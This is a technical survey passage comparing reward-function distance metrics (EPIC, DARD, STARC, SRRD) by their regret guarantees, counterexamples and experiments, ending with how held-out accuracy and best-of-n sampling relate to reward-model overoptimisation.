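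The 16 is the product of factors of 2, 2 and 4 from three stages of the proof. Over the coverage distribution, the standardised rewards differ by at most 2D on average. At any time step, the average difference under a policy is at most K times as large. Summing over discounted time divides by 1 − γ, so swapping one standardised reward for the other changes a policy's return by at most 2KD/(1 − γ). Regret involves two such changes, one for each optimal policy, which doubles the bound. Converting back to the original units of reward A multiplies it by up to 4‖R_A‖₂.

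The guarantee covers any dynamics that satisfy the coverage condition, including environments nobody has tested, which a rollout can't do. But the bound is very loose. In the two-state example with two actions, stay and switch, uniform coverage gives K = 8, ‖R_A‖₂ is 0.5, and the bound on regret is about 57. The best possible return under A from state 1 is 1.33 and the worst is 0, so no policy could lose more than 1.33. The distance would have to fall to about 0.01 before the bound dropped below that maximum. The theorem does establish that regret goes to zero as the distance does, provided coverage is adequate.

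The theorem's constant also doesn't strictly apply to most of the paper's experiments. The proof assumes the canonical rewards have mean zero over the coverage distribution, which the paper shows only for coverage that draws state, action and next state independently. Most of the experiments instead take steps from rollouts, where the next state depends on the state and action. For continuous environments, the paper replaces K with a measure of how far probability would have to move to turn the coverage distribution into the policy's own, and requires rewards to change smoothly. Without smoothness, a policy could follow a path so thin that the coverage distribution gives it zero probability, and the reward there could be anything.

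A large EPIC distance does not guarantee high regret. If the next state is random regardless of what the agent does, every policy has the same expected return, so regret is zero for any pair of rewards, however far apart. Gleave and colleagues point out that this rules out a lower bound on regret in arbitrary environments for any reward distance, including EPIC. Skalse and colleagues have since proved that distances of EPIC's type also fail a stricter version of the upper bound.

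### Two simpler comparisons

The team had no established method to compare EPIC against, so they devised two baselines. The more obvious one, episode return correlation (ERC), collects a set of trajectories, computes each one's return under both rewards, and takes the Pearson distance between the two lists of returns. It is quick and easy to program. Shaping doesn't affect the result if every trajectory starts and ends in the same state, because it then shifts all returns by the same amount.

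The problem arises when the starting state varies. Suppose half the runs begin in X and half in Y, and we give X a potential of a million. Every return from X drops by a million. If we do this to both rewards, their returns look almost perfectly correlated, whatever the rewards were to begin with. If we use plus a million for one reward and minus a million for the other, their returns look almost perfectly negatively correlated, even though the best behaviour under each reward is the same as before in both cases.

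Nearest point in the equivalence class (NPEC) handles shaping by searching all the scaled and shaped versions of reward A for the one closest to reward B. It adjusts only A, because scaling both rewards towards zero would make any two match. The result still depends on B's scale, so NPEC divides it by the distance from B to the nearest reward that treats all policies alike. The normalized distance isn't always symmetric. In one example from the paper, it is 0.5 in one direction and 1 in the other. Outside small grids, the search requires training a neural network to represent the potential. The search may stop short of the minimum in both the numerator and the denominator, so the final estimate can be too high or too low. In simulated running and hopping tasks, the estimate was often above 1, even though the true distance can't be.

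Both failures occur in PointMass, where an agent accelerates left or right along a line to reach the origin. There are four rewards: one that equals 1 near the origin, a shaped version of it, and a version of each with a penalty for effort. The EPIC distance between equivalent pairs was less than 0.001. The ERC distance was 0.56 for one equivalent pair because the starting position varies, and the NPEC distance was 0.58 for an equivalent pair because the NPEC search didn't find the match.

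The paper's main text gives 31 hours for the NPEC comparisons, but its timing table lists 29,769 seconds, a little over eight hours, for the same 25 comparisons. In that table, EPIC took just under two hours, and a rougher version took 17 seconds. Training policies on the rewards, with three random seeds each, would have taken about four hours.

The 17-second run still required about 17 million queries to the reward functions, because EPIC estimates m(s) for every step it compares by averaging over a sample of actions and next states, and the run used 4,096 steps and 4,096 samples. The full-precision version used about a billion queries. These numbers are easily manageable when the reward function is a small network or a piece of code, but not when the target is human judgment, which is why the proxy and the triangle inequality matter in practice.

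ERC can capture similarities that EPIC misses. In the hopping task, EPIC gave distances of around 0.71 between running and backflipping rewards, as if they were unrelated, while ERC rated them closer when both favoured the same direction of travel. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses a similar idea. It grades a learned reward by comparing its ranking of a set of trajectories with the ground-truth ranking, because training even one policy in its environments takes substantial resources. Ranking whole trajectories still has the starting-state problem, since shaping can move every trajectory from one starting state up or down the ranking.

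### Learned rewards in a maze

The most useful test of EPIC is whether a small distance to the target predicts good behaviour after training. Gleave and colleagues tested this in PointMaze, where an agent has to get around a wall to reach a goal. They learned four rewards from synthetic data based on a known target. They fitted one to reward labels and one to comparisons between trajectories. The other two came from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which learns from an expert's demonstrations by training a reward together with a policy, called the generator. One AIRL reward depended only on states, and the other on states and actions.

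The researchers then trained new policies from scratch on each reward, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved so that a policy from the first maze would run into it. The distances below use coverage from a mixture of random and expert actions. Returns are measured under the target reward, and those for the new policies are averaged over nine training runs. Less negative returns are better.

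| Reward | EPIC distance to target | Generator's return | New policy, original maze | New policy, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target itself | under 0.001 | n/a | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Reward labels | 0.026 | n/a | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Comparisons | 0.057 | n/a | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.404 | −5.43 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.894 | −5.05 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

The distances separate the two good rewards from the two bad ones, even for a maze that wasn't used to compute them, but they are less informative within each pair. The reward from comparisons is twice as far from the target as the reward from labels, yet it produced better policies in the changed maze. Those policies even outperformed the ones trained on the target itself, presumably because the reward from comparisons was easier to learn from. Between the two AIRL rewards the distance more than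 doubles, but the returns are terrible in both cases. With four learned rewards in two clusters, this is decent evidence that the distance can separate good rewards from bad ones, but weak evidence that it can rank them more finely. The paper adds some support by reporting that distance and regret fell together for rewards saved partway through training.

EPIC distances also changed less than NPEC and ERC distances when the coverage distribution changed. Whether the steps came from only random actions, only expert actions or the mixture, each learned reward's EPIC distance varied by less than a factor of two, and the order of the four never changed. Under NPEC, the states-only AIRL reward was 96 times as far from the target as the comparison reward with random actions, but only about twice as far with expert ones. Under ERC, the ratio fell from 22 to 1.5. However, under two of the three distributions,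 EPIC failed to detect the fault in a reward designed to produce a misleading result, which was wrong only in a place that agents rarely visit.

The generator column shows that both AIRL generators did about as well as a policy trained on the target. But new policies trained on the same rewards failed badly, so anyone who judged the rewards by their generators would have wrongly accepted both. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards were reasonable on the steps the generator took by the end of training, but not on the steps an untrained policy takes.

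### Rewards that work for only one policy

Comparison-based rewards can fail in the same way, even though the one in PointMaze didn't. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) froze learned rewards and trained new agents on them. They call the agent whose trajectories were compared the sampler, and the new agent the relearner. In a simulated running task, they kept the number of comparisons fixed but varied how long the sampler trained between rounds of comparisons, so that its total training ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps. More sampler training improved the sampler's performance but worsened the relearner's.

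They suggest that a well-trained sampler mostly produces good running, so nearly all the comparisons are between two good stretches. The reward model then learns little about the difference between bad and mediocre running, which a new agent needs to learn first. This remains a hypothesis, and the same change had no significant effect in their small grid environments.

One of those grids shows another way a learned reward can fail when a new agent trains on it. The agent earns reward for staying in the inner of two rooms. The sampler mostly stays there, so almost no comparisons involve the outer room, and a single network may assign a spot there more reward than anywhere inside. The sampler never finds that spot, but a relearner might. With one network, some relearners did much better than their samplers, and almost as many ended up with close to zero return. When the researchers averaged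 five networks, these spurious peaks shrank, and every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers' performance hardly changed, so it would not have shown that the averaged reward was safer to reuse.

Some rewards pass this test. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* trained new policies on its corrected rewards for traffic control, glucose monitoring and pandemic response, and the policies were near-optimal in all three. But in glucose monitoring, performance got worse when the new policy trained for much longer than the policies used during the repair. The paper recommends training for the same number of steps as during the repair. That is sensible for someone who only wants a working policy, but it means the reward can be trusted only up to a certain amount of optimisation.

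### EPIC as a score for learned rewards

Researchers now use EPIC as an off-the-shelf measure of reward quality. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies it to vision-language models, which take in both images and text, used as reward models for control tasks. Fine-tuning brought their rewards closer to the ground truth in every environment tested, and agents trained on the fine-tuned versions also learned faster. The paper describes EPIC as capturing only the differences that affect optimal behaviour. That is true across all possible dynamics, but not within one environment. In the two-state example, A and B are 0.447 apart but have the same best plan.

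*Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) uses a shortcut for rewards that depend only on the state. For these, m(s) equals R(s), so the canonical form reduces to γ times the difference between the next state's reward and the average reward. Multiplying by γ and subtracting a constant don't affect correlation, so EPIC becomes the Pearson distance between the two original rewards, with no need for canonicalisation.

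That paper scores how well a model predicts an agent's progress on a task and reports the average distance across trajectories. Computing a separate correlation for each trajectory is less strict than computing one for all of them, because each trajectory gets its own scale and constant. A model that scored every moment of a failed attempt above every moment of a successful one could still have a distance of zero, as long as the scores within each attempt matched true progress after adjusting for that attempt's scale and constant.

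## Distances that use the environment's dynamics: DARD, STARC and SRRD

EPIC's canonical form averages a reward over random transitions between states, many of them impossible. A neural network reward could output anything for an impossible transition, and that output affects the canonical value of every ordinary transition. EPIC may therefore assign a large distance to two rewards that agree on every transition an agent can make.

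In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) point out that a learned reward is likely to give arbitrary scores to impossible steps, such as a home robot teleporting across a room. Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) uses the environment's dynamics, or a learned model of them, to keep the comparison close to steps that can happen.

### Averaging over neighbours

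DARD keeps the shape of EPIC's canonical form and changes the states it averages over:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)].

A is still a random action, but S′ is now a state reached by taking a random action in s, and S″ is a state reached by taking a random action in s′. The first two averages cancel the potentials of s and s′ but leave the average potentials of S′ and S″, which the last average removes. Two rewards that differ only by shaping therefore get the same canonical form. DARD then takes the Pearson distance between canonical forms, as EPIC does.

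The last average can include impossible steps. It uses rewards for steps from S′ to S″, but S″ is chosen from the states that can follow s′, and it may not be able to follow S′. For example, when the robot steps from the middle of the left edge onto the paint, S′ may be the top-left corner and S″ may be the charging station, which the robot can't reach from that corner in one move. Wulfe and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that these steps are much closer to possible ones than the steps EPIC uses.

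The tests of DARD used two simulated environments. In Bouncing Balls, an agent steers towards a goal among balls that bounce at random. In Reacher, a robot arm moves its tip to a target. Each environment has a known target reward and five candidates to compare with it. One candidate is the target with shaping added. Another is the same shaped reward but returns random noise for any impossible step. The remaining three are neural networks. One was fitted to the shaped reward's values on steps from the environment, one to its values on shuffled steps that join states at random (as EPIC does), and one to comparisons between trajectories.

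The distances below were computed using steps from an agent that acts at random. The returns are those of policies trained on each candidate reward and evaluated under the target reward. All values are averages over five runs. Policies trained on the target itself had returns of 9.6 in Bouncing Balls and 82.4 in Reacher.

| Candidate | Balls: DARD | Balls: EPIC | Balls: return | Reacher: DARD | Reacher: EPIC | Reacher: return |
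|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaped target | 0.000 | 0.000 | 12.0 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 78.4 |
| Noise on impossible steps | 0.000 | 0.642 | 12.2 | 0.000 | 0.529 | 83.4 |
| Labels, shuffled steps | 0.012 | 0.014 | 11.9 | 0.031 | 0.027 | 80.4 |
| Labels, real steps | 0.028 | 0.690 | 12.0 | 0.050 | 0.182 | 82.3 |
| Comparisons | 0.110 | 0.697 | 10.8 | 0.064 | 0.165 | 32.8 |

The two networks fitted to labels produced equally good policies in Bouncing Balls, but their EPIC distances from the target are 0.014 and 0.690. They differ only in whether their training included impossible steps, so those steps account for nearly all of the larger distance. Under DARD, both networks are close to the target, and the comparison reward is furthest from it in both environments.

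The size of EPIC's error in Bouncing Balls is partly due to the experiment's design. The team gave the networks hand-picked input features, including a squared distance between s and s′, chosen because it goes badly wrong on impossible steps. EPIC's error was smaller in Reacher, where the networks received the plain state, action and next state. EPIC still ranked the two ordinary learned rewards in the wrong order there, but their distances, 0.182 and 0.165, differ by only about one and a half standard errors.

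DARD ranked those two rewards correctly in Reacher, with the reward fitted to labels at 0.050 from the target and the comparison reward at 0.064. But the policy trained on the first earned 82 and the policy trained on the second earned 33, a gap too large to predict from the distances. DARD distances also depend heavily on the coverage distribution. With steps from an expert, the reward fitted to labels was 0.184 from the target, nearly three times as far as the comparison reward was with random steps. DARD distances are therefore comparable only when they come from the same coverage distribution.

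Replacing the true dynamics with a learned model barely changed most of the results. The exception was Reacher with expert steps, where the distance between the target and the reward fitted to labels fell from 0.184 to 0.143. Small errors in the predicted next states made the two rewards look more alike than they were, which is more dangerous than making them look less alike.

DARD also works poorly when neighbouring steps have nearly the same reward, because subtracting the neighbours' average removes most of the signal and leaves the network's noise. In the PointMaze environment from EPIC's own tests, DARD's distance between the target and a reward fitted to labels was 0.195, while EPIC's was 0.015. When the team made each time step five times longer, so that neighbouring steps differed more, DARD's distance fell to 0.016. They had already lengthened Reacher's time step for the same reason.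 Short time steps and smooth rewards are common in robotics, so this problem affects the physical tasks that DARD otherwise suits best.

### Three states in a ring

Gleave and colleagues proved a regret bound for EPIC, but Wulfe and colleagues didn't prove one for DARD. Skalse and colleagues explain why EPIC's proof doesn't carry over to DARD. EPIC's canonical form is a shaped version of the original reward, but the last average in DARD's depends jointly on s and s′, and no potential can produce such a term. It is therefore unclear whether DARD's canonical form ranks policies the way the original reward does. Applying DARD's transformation a second time may also change the result, although a reward already in standard form should stay the same.

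They also show that impossible steps can still affect DARD. Suppose an environment has three states and two actions, a₁ and a₂, and both actions move the agent from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 3 back to 1. Two reward functions give 0 for every possible step. For impossible steps, one gives 1 for a₁ and 0 for a₂, and the other does the reverse. Every policy has a return of 0 under both reward functions, so they are equivalent. But with a discount factor of 0.9 and steps drawn uniformly, the DARD distance between them is 0.998, almost the maximum.

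This counterexample compares the rewards on steps whose state, action and next state are drawn independently. In their experiments, Wulfe and colleagues instead took steps from rollouts, which would exclude every disputed step in the ring. The extreme result would then disappear, but the underlying problem would remain, because DARD's last average can still include impossible steps, such as the robot's jump from the corner to the charging station.

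### STARC in three steps

Skalse and colleagues based their distance, STARC (STAndardised Reward Comparison), on how a reward function orders policies. Scaling and shaping preserve that ordering, and EPIC and DARD are unaffected by both. STARC is also unaffected by S′-redistribution, a third order-preserving change, which can alter individual rewards as long as the average reward over the possible next states stays the same.

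A STARC metric first canonicalises each reward with a linear function c, which removes shaping and S′-redistribution and nothing else. It then normalises the result, dividing it by its size as measured by some norm n, which removes scale. Finally it measures the distance between the two normalised rewards with a metric m. In symbols,

d(R₁, R₂) = m(s(R₁), s(R₂)), where s(R) = c(R)/n(c(R)).

If c(R) is zero everywhere, all policies are equally good under R, and s(R) is also zero. STARC is a family of distances, one for each suitable choice of c, n and m.

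The most practical choice of c is value-adjusted levelling. The tester picks any policy π and works out its value function V, where V(s) is the expected return from state s when the agent follows π. The canonical reward is

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

where S′ is now a next state drawn from the actual dynamics for s and a. Averaging over S′ removes redistribution. The value function removes shaping, because adding a potential Φ to the reward lowers V(s) by exactly Φ(s), and the changes cancel. V depends on the reward, so each reward needs its own, but π has to be the same for all of them.

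For example, suppose there are two states, the discount factor is 0.5 and state 2 is a dead end. In state 1 the agent can stay or cross, and the target gives 1 for crossing. Let π toss a coin in state 1. Its value in state 2 is 0. In state 1 it crosses half the time and otherwise faces the same choice one step later, so

V(1) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 × V(1),

which gives V(1) = 2/3. The canonical value of crossing is 1 − 2/3 + 0 = 1/3, the canonical value of staying is 0 − 2/3 + 0.5 × 2/3 = −1/3, and every canonical value in state 2 is 0. If someone first shapes the target with a potential of 2 in state 2, the reward for crossing becomes 2 and the reward for sitting in state 2 becomes −1, but the canonical values come out the same.

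If a candidate matches the target but also deducts 10 for stepping from state 2 back to state 1, the STARC distance between them is zero, because that step can't happen and so has no weight in the average. The EPIC distance between the same two rewards, with uniform distributions, is 0.87.

### The angle between two rewards

The visit counts of all policies form a solid region, and each reward corresponds to the direction in which returns rise fastest. Much of that direction may lie outside the dimensions the region spans, where no policy can go. On the painted floor, a reward has 324 numbers, but the region has only 27 dimensions. To compare two rewards, we can project both onto those dimensions and measure the angle between them. Every STARC distance equals that angle up to constant factors.

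The angle determines how badly one reward can mislead someone who cares about the other. If it is zero, the two rewards rank every pair of policies the same way. If it is some larger θ, up to a right angle, one can choose two policies on opposite sides of a ball inside the region that have equal returns under the candidate but whose returns under the target differ by an amount proportional to sin θ. Someone relying on the candidate has no reason to avoid the worse policy. Skalse and colleagues use this construction to show that a large distance always comes with a real disagreement about behaviour.

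They call a distance sound if a small value guarantees low regret. Let G₁ and G₂ be the expected returns under R₁ and R₂, and let W₁ be the difference between the best and worst returns any policy can get under R₁. A distance d is sound if there is a constant U such that, whenever R₂ rates policy π₂ at least as high as π₁,

G₁(π₁) − G₁(π₂) ≤ U · W₁ · d(R₁, R₂).

The left side is the return under R₁ that someone loses by switching from π₁ to π₂ because π₂ scores at least as well under R₂. The inequality covers every pair of policies, including the one where π₁ is optimal under R₁ and π₂ is optimal under R₂.

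A distance is complete if low regret also guarantees a small value. Formally, there must be a positive constant L such that, for any two rewards, some pair of policies with G₂(π₂) ≥ G₂(π₁) has

G₁(π₁) − G₁(π₂) ≥ L · W₁ · d(R₁, R₂).

The definition also requires the distance between two rewards to be zero if, under each reward, all policies have the same return. Soundness prevents misleadingly small distances, and completeness prevents misleadingly large ones. Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC metric is sound and complete when the environment has finitely many states and actions.

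They then prove that nothing very different can have both. If d and d′ are both sound and complete, there are positive constants ℓ and u such that

ℓ · d(R₁, R₂) ≤ d′(R₁, R₂) ≤ u · d(R₁, R₂)

for every pair of rewards. On this basis they describe STARC as essentially a complete answer to how one should measure the distance between rewards. That is fair as a statement about which distances shrink to zero together. It doesn't mean that all STARC metrics rank candidates the same way. If u is ten times ℓ, one metric may put candidate X closer to the target than candidate Y while another metric reverses them. The theorem also leaves U and L unspecified, so a distance of 0.1 doesn't by itself translate into a percentage of lost return.

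### How EPIC can have a regret bound and still be unsound

Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC isn't sound in any environment. They also extend Gleave and colleagues' regret bound from optimal policies to every pair of policies, under any dynamics. These results are compatible because they scale regret differently. EPIC's bound multiplies the distance by the size of the reward function, ‖R₁‖₂, while soundness multiplies it by W₁, the range of returns that policies can get. ‖R₁‖₂ can be large even when W₁ is small, because it includes rewards on steps that never happen.

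The dead-end example shows that the EPIC distance can be close to 0 even when training on the candidate leads to the worst possible return under the target. Suppose the target gives 1 for crossing and the candidate gives −1. An agent trained on the candidate never crosses, so it gets the worst possible return under the target, and the EPIC distance is 1. Adding a number k to both rewards for the impossible step from state 2 back to state 1 changes neither the agent's behavior nor its return. But a large k dominates both canonical rewards and makes them look alike. The EPIC distance drops to 0.08 for k = 10 and to 0.0008 for k = 1,000.

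The regret bound still holds because ‖R₁‖₂ grows as fast as the distance shrinks, so their product stays at about 0.4. With the constants from Gleave and colleagues' theorem, the bound is roughly 100 however large k gets, while no policy can lose more than 1. The bound is therefore too loose to be useful, and someone who looked only at the distance of 0.0008 would accept a candidate that is exactly wrong.

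Measuring regret against W₁ seems better for judging a candidate in a known environment. Losing one point matters far more if a policy could have earned only one than if it could have earned a thousand, and rewards for impossible steps don't affect how much it could have earned.

EPIC isn't complete either. Suppose a reward is nonzero for only one action in one state, where it is 1 if the agent lands in state 1 and 0.5 if it lands in state 2. A second reward swaps these two values. Whatever the dynamics, both rewards rank policies the same way, by how often they take that action in that state, with later occurrences counting for less. But shaping and scaling can't turn one reward into the other, and with two states, two actions and a discount factor of 0.5, EPIC puts them 0.40 apart.

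### Thousands of random environments

To test whether the theory matters in practice, Skalse and colleagues generated random environments with 32 states and 4 actions and compared 49,152 pairs of rewards. They computed 223 pseudometrics for these pairs, using different combinations of canonicalisation, norm and distance, and measured how well each one correlated with the regret between optimal policies.

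EPIC's correlation with regret was 0.778 and DARD's was 0.782. Value-adjusted levelling with the same L2 norms reached 0.856. Replacing the L2 norm with the L1 norm, which sums absolute values, raised this to 0.873. Eight of the ten best pseudometrics used value-adjusted levelling. The other two used a version that removes shaping but not redistribution.

Value-adjusted levelling beat EPIC's canonicalisation in 40 of the 42 combinations of norm and distance. But the choice of norm can matter far more than the choice of canonicalisation. When the researchers combined EPIC's canonical form with norms based on the largest value, the correlation fell from 0.778 to 0.052. The version without redistribution could match the full one if the norm weighted each step by its probability under the dynamics, which gives impossible steps no weight. Much of the benefit may therefore come from ignoring steps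 that can't happen.

### A true distance of zero, estimated at 0.90

A computer can calculate value functions and distances exactly in environments with 32 states, but in larger ones a tester has to estimate them from samples. Skalse and colleagues used value-adjusted levelling and L2 norms to estimate distances in Reacher, which has continuous states and actions. On this scale, equivalent rewards are 0 apart, unrelated ones about 1.41, and opposite ones 2.

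| Candidate | Estimated distance from target |
|---|---|
| Target with random shaping | 0.90 |
| Target plus a weaker reward for a second goal | 1.26 |
| Random reward | 1.38 |
| Negative of the target | 1.71 |

The estimated distances put the rewards in the right order, and Skalse and colleagues conclude that the errors aren't a fundamental problem for ranking rewards. But the shaped target's distance should be 0 and was estimated at 0.90, which corresponds to a correlation of only 0.6 between two equivalent rewards. They suggest that noise always increases the estimate because it is a sum of absolute values, but this can't explain why the estimate for the negated target was below its correct value of 2. Independent noise in the two canonical rewards would explain both errors, because it weakens any correlation, positive or negative, and so moves every distance towards 1.41, the distance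 between uncorrelated rewards.

This matters most for small differences, which a careful designer would want to find. If noise shrinks all correlations by the same factor, a candidate whose true distance is 0.3 would have an estimated distance of about 0.93, compared with 0.90 for a perfect candidate. A tester would need very precise estimates to tell the two apart. The candidate with a second goal is misspecified, and its estimate is closer to the random reward's than to the shaped target's.

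A tester can measure the noise by shaping the target at random and estimating the distance between the shaped and original versions, as this experiment did. Any candidate whose estimate is near that baseline may be equivalent to the target or moderately wrong. The guarantee that a small distance means low regret is of little help in an environment like this one, because no estimate is small.

### When most of the steps are missing

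STARC's estimates require the tester to sample next states and query both rewards on them. Sometimes the tester has only a record of steps that agents took, with a reward for each, and can't query the reward for any other step. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) considers this case. A 10 by 10 grid has 10,000 pairs of squares, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 different steps, and a few recorded runs will contain only some of these.

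EPIC estimates an average reward from a sample by adding up the rewards present and dividing by the number there would be with no steps missing, so missing steps count as rewards of zero. Nyanhongo and colleagues measured the resulting error in a setting with eight states and one action, where every step has a reward of 1 plus random shaping, with potentials of up to 20 in size. The canonical value of any step should be 0. Over 1,000 simulations, EPIC's value for one particular step had a standard deviation of 0 with all steps present, 2.84 with about 33% missing and 7.36 with about 77% missing, at which point the leftover shaping was several times larger than the underlying reward.

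Their alternative is the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD). It starts like DARD, with averages over the neighbours of s and s′, but replaces DARD's last average with one over all recorded steps, so that the canonical form reflects more than the immediate surroundings. On its own this change would leave some shaping behind, and four further terms cancel it:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄) + γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) − γR(S₂, A, S₆) + γR(S₃, A, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, A, S₅)].

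S₁ stands for the states that follow s′, and S₂ for those that follow s, excluding any where the run ends. S₃ stands for the states from which recorded steps start, and S₄ for the states that follow them. S₅ stands for the states that follow S₁, and S₆ for those that follow S₂. All but the last two averages therefore use steps from a state to one of its actual successors. The last two use steps from S₃ to S₆ and from S₄ to S₅, which may be missing from the record, but some will normally be there because S₂ is part of S₃ and S₁ is part of S₄.

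Nyanhongo and colleagues prove that regret goes to zero as the SRRD distance does. They also bound the shaping that each method may leave behind in a sparse sample, relative to the largest value its canonical form could take. If M is the largest potential and Z the largest unshaped reward, the bounds are M/(3Z) for SRRD, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/Z for EPIC. These bounds support SRRD less than they seem to, because part of its advantage comes from dividing by a larger number. The largest possible canonical value grows with the number of terms in the formula, and SRRD has eight terms while the others have four. The proof also assumes that hardly any steps between a state and its successors are missing.

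The experiments are more convincing. On 20-by-20 grids, the team used sampled steps to compare a reward with a shaped copy of it, so the true distance was always zero. SRRD's estimates approached zero with fewer samples than DARD's or EPIC's. When agents could move only to adjacent squares, the samples always covered less than 10% of all conceivable steps, and EPIC did almost as badly as a Pearson distance without canonicalisation.

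### Recognising agents by their rewards

For larger domains, Nyanhongo and colleagues tested whether the distances could identify which agent a reward came from. They created agents with different behaviour, recorded sets of trajectories from each, and obtained a reward for each set by hand or by inverse reinforcement learning. A classifier then matched each new reward to an agent using the nearest labelled rewards. They ran this test in seven domains, including the strategy game StarCraft II, robot manipulation and hospital records, with four kinds of reward in each.

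SRRD was the most accurate in 23 of the 28 combinations. It significantly outperformed EPIC in 22 and DARD in 24. In StarCraft II, with the game's own score as the reward, SRRD was right 76.5% of the time, compared with 69.5% for DARD, 67.4% for EPIC and 65.5% for the plain Pearson distance. The gains elsewhere were often small. On the hospital records with hand-specified rewards, SRRD reached 59.2% and EPIC 56.5%. SRRD's average gain over EPIC across all 28 combinations was just under four percentage points.

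SRRD tended to have a larger lead on hand-specified rewards, to which the team had added random shaping in three of the domains. Adding shaping is a reasonable way to test whether a method removes it, but it doesn't show how much shaping rewards contain in practice. The task also provides little information about regret, because a distance can be used to identify two rewards as coming from the same agent without measuring how much return an agent would lose by pursuing one instead of the other.

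### Does a value function defeat the purpose?

Nyanhongo and colleagues didn't include STARC in these tests. They object that it relies on value functions, which a tester must compute by policy evaluation, an iterative process that can take about as much computation as learning a policy. They find this somewhat contradictory, because the reason for comparing rewards directly is to avoid that computation.

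Skalse and colleagues had already shown that value-adjusted levelling works with any fixed policy, including one that acts at random. The tester trains a network to predict that policy's returns and never updates the policy. This avoids the parts of reinforcement learning that make the rollout method unreliable, such as exploration and the risk that training settles on a poor policy. The policy's visit counts don't depend on the reward either, so the tester can reuse the same runs for every candidate whose reward can be queried. The proof also allows the value function to come from a different environment, chosen to make the calculation easy.

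In principle, then, the argument for STARC is stronger. Evaluating one random policy takes much less work than training a good policy for every candidate. SRRD isn't especially light on computation either, since its computing time grows in the same way as DARD's and faster than EPIC's when samples are large. But the Reacher results show that using value functions reduces accuracy, even if the computing time is acceptable. And someone with only a fixed record of steps may be unable to sample the next states that STARC needs. SRRD was built for that situation, although no canonical form can recover differences in states that no sample contains.

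### One environment at a time

A distance that uses the dynamics is more accurate because it ignores differences that can't affect behaviour, but the result is specific to those dynamics. Wulfe and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend DARD for physical settings where the dynamics are unlikely to change between learning and deployment. Skalse and colleagues don't consider it a meaningful limitation, since a tester who expects the reward to be used in another environment can compute the distance with that environment's dynamics.

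That works if the tester knows what the other environment will be. In the dead-end example, the target gives 1 for crossing from state 1 to state 2, and the candidate also deducts 10 for the impossible step back. The STARC distance is correctly zero, because every policy gets the same return under both rewards. Now suppose the step back becomes possible. Under the target, the best plan is to go back and forth, which returns 1.33. An agent trained on the candidate crosses once and stays put, which returns 1, a quarter less. The EPIC distance of 0.87 reflects a difference between the rewards that matters only after this change.

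If the designer wrote the −10 deliberately, EPIC's warning is useful. If the candidate is a neural network, the −10 may be an accident of training on data that never included the step. A tester who counts such accidents will reject good rewards, as EPIC did in Bouncing Balls. Ignoring them means recomputing the distance whenever the dynamics change, preferably after collecting data on the steps that have become possible.

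## What a low error says about the behaviour that follows

EPIC, DARD and STARC all compare a candidate with a target that the tester can query. Someone building a reward model for a chatbot has no such target, only a collection of human comparisons. The usual practice is to train on most of them, set the rest aside and count how often the finished reward model agrees with people on the comparisons it hasn't seen. This is held-out accuracy. Razin and colleagues define it, for a prompt x, as the probability that

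sign(r̂(x, y) − r̂(x, y′)) = sign(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)),

where r̂ is the candidate, r is the target, and the pair of responses y and y′ comes from some chosen distribution. The score for a test set is the average over its prompts.

Measuring accuracy requires only people's choices between responses, not numerical scores. Accuracy is also unaffected by harmless changes to a reward model, such as adding a constant to the score of every response to one prompt. But it ignores the size of errors. A reward model that scores a fluent falsehood a hundredth of a point above the truth loses as much accuracy as one that scores it ten points above.

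The result also depends on the responses in the test set, which other language models usually wrote before the policy's training began. Training then makes high-scoring responses more likely, including those whose scores are too high, so the policy moves towards the reward model's mistakes and away from the test data, where they were rare.

Held-out comparisons can also share the faults of the training data. If annotators favour confident answers, a reward model that has learned to do the same will score well on their held-out comparisons. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) makes the same point about having people judge a trained policy, where human approval is both the training signal and the test, so failures in one tend to go with failures in the other.

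### The best of a hundred

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest way to optimise against a reward model, because it leaves the language model unchanged. The language model writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score.

Suppose 1% of the responses to a prompt are worthless, but the reward model scores them above all the others. It makes no other ranking errors. Two random responses include exactly one worthless response with probability 2 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 2%, so the reward model's accuracy is about 98%. But if the user is given the highest-scoring of 100 random responses, that response is worthless whenever the batch contains at least one worthless response, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

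To see how this affects quality, suppose the target reward is 0 for the worthless responses and spread evenly between 0 and 1 for the rest.

| Responses per batch (n) | Chance of an overvalued response | Average target reward of the chosen response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.50 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.77 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.82 |
| 16 | 15% | 0.80 |
| 70 | 51% | 0.49 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.36 |

The reward model's score for the chosen response rises with every increase in n. The target reward peaks at about n = 10, and by n = 70 the user would do better with a single response picked at random. Researchers call this pattern reward model overoptimisation, usually citing a 2022 paper by Gao, Schulman and Hilton.

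*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula for how far best-of-n sampling moves the policy from its starting point. The KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.4 for n = 10 and 3.6 for n = 100. In the example, that increase takes the policy from its best result to one worse than with no selection.

### When a small error is small enough

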